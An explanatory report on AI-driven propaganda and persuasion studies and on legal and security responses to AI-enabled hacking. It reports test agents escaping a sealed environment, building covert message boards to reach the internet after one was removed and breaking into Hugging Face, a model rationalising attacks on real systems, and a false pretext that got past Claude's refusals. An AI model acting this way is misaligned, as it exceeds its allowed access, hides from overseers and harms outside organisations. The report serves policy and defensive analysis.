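The closest example of an influence operation run by AI may be a commercial service that Anthropic described in April 2025. Its operators sold influence to political clients in several countries and used Claude to manage more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude decided whether each persona should comment on a real user's post, like it, share it or ignore it, and wrote the comments. People still designed the personas and chose the political goals. None of the content went viral.

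The missing parts no longer seem technically difficult. If OpenAI's agents could organise themselves to cheat on a test, similar agents could presumably coordinate social media accounts. Getting the accounts past the platforms' checks and finding real people to talk to would be harder, and a better language model wouldn't necessarily help with either.

A good swarm would also be difficult to detect, because it would look like many unconnected people who happen to agree. Investigators tend to catch careless operations, with copied comments, accounts created on the same day or untranslated words. The Burke Institute, for example, called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Better swarms could already exist unnoticed. To find them, investigators would need other evidence, such as records from inside an AI company or another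 leak like GoLaxy's.

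## Does AI-made propaganda change people's minds?

In experiments, arguing with a chatbot for ten minutes can shift people's opinions on a political issue by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Outside experiments, the effect is probably much smaller, because few people have such conversations and most of the shift fades within months.

Propaganda can change how people vote, what they believe about policies or facts, or whether they trust the news and elections. Most experiments measure opinions about policies, which are easier to study than votes or trust.

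### Talking to 19 models about 707 issues

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

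The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group, and Grok 3 moved them by 9.1. These are averages, which could result from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so a ten-point shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Because most propaganda is read, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about seven points. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that written messages worked, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no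 clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, which makes a three-point difference between conversation and a written message easier to detect.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The experiments also compared different ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Comparison | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's later training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
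| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 draft replies | Open-weight Llama models with and without this step | 2.3 points |
| Size | Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model to pick the draft reply it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a modest computer, where no provider could control its use.

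Personalisation never added more than one point, whether the model was given only the participant's opinion and reasons or was also trained on data about age, gender and politics. This is a reason to doubt that GoLaxy's psychological profiles would make its personas much more convincing, although the profiles could still help a propagandist decide whom to contact.

The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

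The claims also tended to become less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points. That combination made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

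Lying may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may be a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to produce many claims quickly makes some up. An honest campaign could therefore be about as persuasive as a dishonest one, which is worrying if voters can't tell them apart.

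### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The same research group later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still out-persuaded them by 4.6 points. It out-persuaded professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2.

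The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. AI still beat them, by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI seems to win mostly by making more points, not by finding arguments that a champion debater would miss. The contest took place in writing, so it isn't evidence that AI would win a spoken debate.

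Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in that earlier work, conversations packed with information, which are best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

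### Can a chatbot change a vote?

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot conversations about candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them.

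The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 2.3 points according to Science in Poland or 1.51 according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. In Canada and Poland, the shifts reached about ten points, and roughly one person in ten switched their stated vote, according to David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, in The Star's *Studies* (2025).

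A likely reason for the difference is that Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. The largest shift came in a smaller test with 500 people, which Scientific American also describes. It apparently concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, on which few voters would have had a settled view.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

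Rand considers the American effect small but larger than one would expect from campaign adverts. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with real adverts in the same experiment and found that the chatbots were no more persuasive. However, the chatbots' instructions drew on canvassers' training materials and emphasised listening and rapport. A similar approach did badly in the British experiments, so a chatbot that relied on facts might have beaten the adverts.

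### How long does the effect last?

| Experiment | What remained later |
|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 36–42% of the effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues | About a third after more than a month |
| Chen and colleagues, on one immigration policy | 5 of 13 percentage points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 1.9 of 12.9 points after five to ten months |

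After five to ten months, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. AI's effect was still measurable, which suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A propagandist who wants to affect an election would have to reach people shortly before it, or repeatedly.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

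Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI on people who hadn't. They ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the accounts worked. Models drafted 16 replies to a post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. Some replies used only the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher checked every comment before an account posted it.

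*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that personalised AI replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies in the forum's own style 9%. Human commenters earned them 3% of the time, so the team claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive.

When the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done, the moderators complained to the university and informed users in April 2025. The experiment had broken the forum's rule against AI-written comments, and nobody had consented to it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots had also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the researchers' message to the moderators, in which they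 apologised for breaking the rules. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

The university at first stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later emerged that the researchers hadn't followed some of the ethics committee's recommendations, and the lead researcher received a formal warning, Retraction Watch reported. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university then said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

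The results therefore stayed unpublished because of how the researchers got them, not because anybody had shown that they were wrong. But there is no full paper for other researchers to check, and the summary leaves several reasons for doubt:

- The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had been deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate would look too high.
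- The human figure came from ordinary comments, not from people whom the researchers had randomly assigned to reply to the same posts. Many of those commenters presumably put in little effort, while the AI's comments were the best of 16 drafts.
- A delta can mark a small change of mind, and nobody checked whether it lasted. People on this forum have also asked strangers to change their minds, which most voters never do.
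- The invented identities may have persuaded some people. If so, the experiment partly measured the effect of lying about who is speaking.

The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The comment total probably includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts, which would explain why this rate is lower than most of the team's figures.

The experiment is better evidence about whether AI-written comments can go undetected. According to the team, no forum user said they suspected that AI had written the comments, and users rewarded many of them. An influence operation could do the same without having a researcher check each comment for harm.

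### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The best evidence on persuasion in everyday use comes from a field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

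One group's assistant secretly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's opinion.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions normally vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed support by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

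One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the assistant still mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention.

Even among people who saw the arguments, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation where it came up, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. A more forceful assistant might persuade more people, but users were already more likely to call this one biased and less willing to recommend it.

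The experiment covered one issue, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. Its results are most relevant to cases where an AI company tries to influence its own customers or someone secretly alters a chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence about fake accounts on social media, which can post about politics constantly without seeming odd.

### From an experiment to an electorate

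Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to find out how many people would talk to a political chatbot. One advert offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Suppose a campaign showed the same advert to 130 million American adults five weeks before an election. The first four rows of this table follow Chen and colleagues, and the last two add further assumptions.

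| Step | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 130 million adults see the advert | 130,000,000 |
| Attention | 73 in every 8,253 have a conversation | 1,150,000 |
| Immediate effect | Support for the policy rises by 13 percentage points | 150,000 |
| Decay | 5 of those 13 points remain on election day | 57,500 |
| Real conditions | The effect is 14% as large as in the experiment | 8,000 |
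| Turnout | 60% of these people vote | 4,800 |

If turnout were 60% among everyone who saw the advert, 4,800 votes would be about 0.006% of the votes they cast.

The 14% is the least certain number. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in an experiment carries over to YouTube, and 14% was the median estimate. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which would leave between about 350 and 21,000 votes. People who choose to talk to a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start. With no reduction, the campaign would gain about 34,500 votes, or 0.04%.

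The estimate also assumes that everyone persuaded to support the policy votes accordingly, that nobody runs a similar campaign for the other side, and that the advert works as well on 130 million people as on 8,253. The policy was cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and opinions of a presidential candidate would probably be harder to change. But newer models may be more persuasive than the one Chen and colleagues used. Even if the effect were three times as large, the estimate would rise from 4,800 votes to only 14,500.

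Getting people's attention matters far more here than persuading them, since more than 99% of the people who saw the advert never had a conversation. At the trial's prices, the whole campaign would cost about $4 million. A foreign government could afford that but would have trouble hiding such a large advertising campaign.

### The case against alarm

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. The large effects many predicted for 2024 didn't appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more.

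Their explanation is mostly about audiences. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon points out that political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and every message competes for limited attention. People also tend to discount information from sources they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) supports this last point, since chatbots were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased.

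The field experiment and the worked estimate both strongly support this argument about votes. The evidence from 2024 is weaker. An election result can't show an effect of half a percentage point, because nobody knows what the result would have been without the propaganda. People also use chatbots much more now than they did in 2024.

One reply is that conversation could reach many more people if people start the conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. However, this reach would mainly benefit the companies that run popular chatbots, because a foreign propagandist can't easily change what those chatbots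 say.

Small effects can also matter in close elections. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which gave him the presidency. Florida has about a fifteenth of the American population, so its share of the 4,800 votes would be around 320. If all of those voters had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by 640 votes. But almost anything could have decided an election that close, including an ordinary advert or bad weather.

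The argument about audiences applies less well to beliefs, especially when people have no strong loyalty to defend. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. That is a good use of persuasion, but in other experiments, people were persuaded to adopt conspiracy theories. A false belief can also do harm without changing a vote, for example by leading someone to refuse a vaccine.

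Propaganda could damage trust without persuading anyone of its message. If people know that videos can be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage called the "liar's dividend". During the 2024 campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns that public figures could use such claims to avoid awkward questions.

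Simon considers lost trust a bigger danger than changed votes, but expects much of it to come from careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations. People might also lose faith in elections because they believe AI is manipulating them, even if it has little influence on them. Exaggerated warnings about AI propaganda could contribute to this.

Researchers have much less evidence about whether AI propaganda erodes trust than about whether it changes opinions. The main persuasion experiments didn't measure whether people lost faith in elections or the news, and a single conversation would be a poor test because that loss may take years. Researchers would also have to separate AI's effect from people's many other reasons for distrusting politicians and journalists.

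## Does the difference between malicious and misaligned change what should be done?

The difference changes what AI developers and courts should do, but it matters much less to an organisation that just wants to keep intruders out. A bank can cancel a stolen password without knowing whether a thief or a misaligned agent took it. The agent's developer needs to know, because banning a customer won't fix the problem if no customer asked for the attack.

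### Matching the remedy to the cause

Refusal training, account bans and classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests and answers) mainly target people who misuse a hosted model, and they don't always work. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals with a false pretext. These measures have much less effect on a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, and none on software that people have already copied, such as ARTEX.

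Alignment training is meant to keep a model from doing things its developers and users don't want. It is the obvious long-term remedy for a model like Mythos 5, which explained away the evidence that it was attacking real systems, but it doesn't stop a builder who wants to cause harm.

Some remedies work against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. A classifier can block a break-in regardless of who wanted it, so a safeguard against misusers might have stopped an attack that no user had ordered. Switching classifiers off for such tests leaves the sealed test environment as the main protection for outsiders, and that environment failed in this case.

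| Measure | Customer misuses a hosted model | Criminal runs a downloaded model | Agent attacks without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps, but jailbreaks and false pretexts can defeat it | Helps little, because further training can remove it | Helps only if the model recognises its own action as an attack |
| Classifiers | Help | No effect | Help if the developer leaves them on |
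| Account bans | Help once the provider notices | No effect | No effect |
| Alignment training | Helps if the model learns to consider outsiders as well as its user | No effect on a builder who wants harm | Addresses the cause |
| Sealed test environments | No effect | No effect | Help during tests, if the seal holds |
| The victim's own security | Helps | Helps | Helps |

### The FBI's advice to potential victims

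The FBI's notice of 5 December 2026 is about criminals and spies, but most of its advice would work equally well against an AI agent that nobody had told to attack.

For example, the FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials, the keys that programs use to log in to other programs, with short-lived ones that allow only specific tasks. The attack on the Greek government body relied on keys from 2022 that nobody had changed, and keys that expired after a day would no longer have worked. Expiry might have come too late to stop Mythos 5 from using a security company's leaked credentials, but narrow permissions could have kept it out of the live database.

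Security teams often fix weaknesses in order of severity. In the notice, the FBI also warns that AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain control of a network, so it advises organisations to start with the weaknesses that lead to critical systems. A forgotten test page and an account with too many permissions might both rank low in severity, but together they could give an attacker access to the customer database.

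If any of the organisation's own AI tools read emails, invoices or other outside material, they should also need a person's approval to make payments, alter records or change settings. This limits what an attacker can do with a prompt injection, as well as the damage if a tool misunderstands an invoice. The approval requirement might not prevent a leak like EchoLeak, because an assistant can give away private information without doing any of those things.

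The most contentious advice is to let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate machines automatically. Waiting for a person to approve each step may be too slow against a tool like ARTEX, but a false alarm could disconnect a machine that a hospital needs. It would be sensible to start by automating actions that are easy to reverse, such as cancelling a password, and to be more careful with equipment that keeps people alive.

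### How the law defines a harmful tool

Lawmakers had to deal with dual-use hacking software long before AI agents existed. The main treaty on computer crime, signed in Budapest in 2001, covers it in Article 6, which the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints with the treaty's official commentary. Countries must outlaw making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems, if the person intends somebody to use it for such an offence. The article excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

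"Primarily" was a compromise. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that. They also rejected the opposite approach of covering every program and relying on the person's intent alone. According to the commentary, the wording they chose will usually exclude dual-use tools. Countries can also opt out of the rule on programs altogether.

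Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is stricter. Section 3A makes it a crime to make or supply a program intending it for use in a computer offence. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in such an offence, even if the supplier hopes it won't be. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The section has no exception for security testing, but tests authorised by the computer's owner don't need one because they aren't computer offences.

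Some commentators worried that the belief test could outlaw web browsers, since people can use them to get into poorly protected computers. The government responded with guidelines for prosecutors. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that, to prosecute a tool's author, they should be able to show that the author developed it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of computer crime. This test is much narrower than the Act's, and narrower even than the treaty's, because a single legitimate purpose would protect the author. But the guidelines only cover when prosecutors should use the Act, and its wording still includes "likely".

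### Would publishing ARTEX be a crime?

ARTEX probably doesn't meet the treaty's test, because a prosecutor would have to prove that Autumn-27 designed it primarily for crime and intended criminals to use it. The author's stated purpose, the dual-use features and the Baidu contest would all make that difficult. Even proof that most users were criminals wouldn't be enough, because the test is about design and intent.

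Someone who modified a copy for a ransomware gang would be much easier to convict, because they would have adapted the program for crime and known what the customer wanted. Under the treaty's commentary, compiling links to a criminal tool also counts as making it available, so a person could commit the offence without hosting any code.

The British belief test might cover people who were still offering ARTEX in late November, after the FBI's first warning, if British courts had jurisdiction over them. It depends on what "likely" means. If it is enough that somebody will probably misuse the tool, the test would cover distributors of every popular penetration-testing program. Oddly, it could also cover a company that published a capable open-weight model and expected some criminals to use it, since Section 3A applies to "any program or data". If a particular recipient must be likely to commit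 a crime, a distributor who sincerely believes that most downloaders are testers has probably done nothing illegal.

The purpose of WormGPT's seller was fairly obvious, but Article 6 covers only tools for unauthorised access, interception and damage. Researchers had WormGPT write a fake-invoice email, which was a tool for fraud. A chatbot sold only for writing such emails might fall outside Article 6, although its seller could still be guilty of helping with the fraud.

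Countries also differ in how their laws treat well-meaning users of these tools. The US Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors protects "good-faith" security research, which it defines as work to find or fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Britain's ban on unauthorised access makes no such allowance for motive, which the CyberUp Campaign criticises in *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors*. A volunteer who ran ARTEX against a hospital without permission, to warn it about its weaknesses, could be committing the same offence as a thief.

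### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Laws against hacking tools don't cover most propaganda, because an influence operation needn't break into anything. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer. Among other practices, it bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met:

- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
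- It leads them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company could break this rule without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect alone can be enough. The ban could therefore apply to some misaligned systems as well as malicious ones. The word "purposefully" makes this less certain, since it seems to require that somebody, or perhaps the system itself, meant to manipulate people.

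The assistant that secretly argued against its users' opinions of basic income for eight weeks was deceptive and was meant to change their minds. But it barely changed them, and a slightly different opinion about basic income isn't obviously a significant harm. The ban would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that posed as a lover and persuaded people to hand over their savings.

The European ban would be hard to apply to most of the influence operations that OpenAI has described. Their operators used AI to draft articles and comments, which people then published, so it is unclear whether the AI system "used" a deceptive technique. It would be even harder to prove that a comment changed anybody's decision. A European fine is also unlikely to deter a Russian propagandist. The ban is more likely to influence companies that do business in Europe and might be tempted to build manipulation into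 a popular product.

### Who answers when nobody intended the harm?

Criminal law is hard to apply to attacks that no person intended. Under the Budapest treaty, breaking into a computer is a crime only if someone does it intentionally. The British Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The treaty holds a company responsible for poor supervision only if that made it possible for a person acting under the company's authority to commit a crime for its benefit. If an AI agent broke in and no employee meant it to, there may be no crime for the company to answer for.

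Civil courts can order a company to pay or to change its behaviour without convicting anyone. Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack test different ways of holding OpenAI responsible.

The first came from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes someone else to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

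LASST relies on a state law, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (published by Public.Law), which took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, and LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

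According to the complaint's most damaging allegation, OpenAI's agents had turned an internal software tool into a covert message board and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built another board. If this is right, OpenAI had good reason to expect more trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. That would be strong evidence of recklessness or negligence, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI knew an agent would enter a particular company's systems.

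LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury itself, because the agents attacked Hugging Face. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident. Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff but hadn't sued.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November on grounds that depend less on who did the hacking. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about those tests. The state wants a court order, the return of profits and a fine of $2,500 for each violation.

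According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That number matters most for foreseeability, but only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before July count towards it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces. This could help its defence if it shows that even careful companies couldn't prevent such escapes, but it could also make it difficult for OpenAI to claim that the problem was a surprise.

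European law may give manufacturers more room to avoid liability. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, points out that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Examining its precautions seems much fairer, because otherwise a company with a badly sealed test environment could use the escape as its excuse.

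### Does a research exemption cover an escape?

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, say the investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act's rules on advanced models.

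The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers raised this in October, when the EU's AI Office sent its requests after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, with duties that often depend on a company placing something on the market. The attacks happened during internal tests, so on this argument the Act wouldn't cover them.

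The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and reduce serious risks begins with a model's main training run and ends only when the provider retires the model. So a company that failed to foresee an escape during a test could have broken the rules before selling anything. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", although OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they had planned only simulations.

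The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better. Research inside a sealed environment can reasonably have lighter rules because outsiders aren't exposed to it, and that reason no longer applies when an agent enters a stranger's database. It is less clear whether the text supports this reading. Reading the exemption too narrowly could also do harm, since a company that fears a fine might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities or be slower to report what went wrong.

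AI incident reporting is already patchy. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require companies to report future incidents. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

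Even a successful investigation might achieve little if it dealt only with the model involved. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can simply say it has shut that model down and now uses another. Pandit suggests that regulators could require safeguards, such as restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. That would suit unintended attacks well, because the faulty test can remain in use after the model is shut down.

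### Should people publish attack tools and open-weight models?

The FBI's notice contains one of the best arguments for publishing attack tools. It warns that traditional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure how well a network withstands attackers who work at human speed. It therefore recommends automated testing, so that organisations find their weaknesses before an automated attacker does. Somebody has to make the testing software, and a small hospital is more likely to use it if it is free. Open code also lets careful users look for hidden backdoors, if they build the program from that code instead of trusting a ready-made package.

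Yu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that such tools could help find weaknesses in a network, whether a defender or an attacker is searching it.

The strongest evidence for restricting these tools is that criminals and state-backed hackers quickly started using ARTEX, and that Vapor Panda attacked many more organisations once it had the software. Defenders may also benefit more slowly than attackers, because they have to fix the weaknesses they find.

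This record probably makes publication look worse than it is. Victims, investigators and journalists report break-ins, but a company that uses ARTEX to find and fix a flaw has no reason to announce it, and nobody has counted those flaws. Withdrawing a tool is also a poor remedy, because law-abiding testers are the people most likely to stop using it when its author asks.

Open-weight models need a separate answer. Keeping a framework such as ARTEX secret achieves little, because one developer wrote it and several similar ones already exist. Withholding a leading model's weights is a more effective barrier, because very few organisations can afford to train such a model, but it also hinders defenders more. A bank may not want to send a map of its network to an outside company, and a hosted model might refuse to help test the network. Open weights also help address misalignment, because independent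 researchers such as Schreiber and Goldstein need models they can retrain and examine.

The barrier doesn't last long, however, because open-weight models trail the best ones by only a few months. The delay helps only if defenders have access to the model during that time and fix their systems before attackers get a similar one, so the case for a delay is stronger than the case for permanent secrecy.

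A company could give security teams early access to a model with fewer restrictions after checking who they are. Small organisations might struggle to qualify. The checks would have to be thorough, because a provider that believed a cover story like GTG-1002's would give attackers the most capable version.
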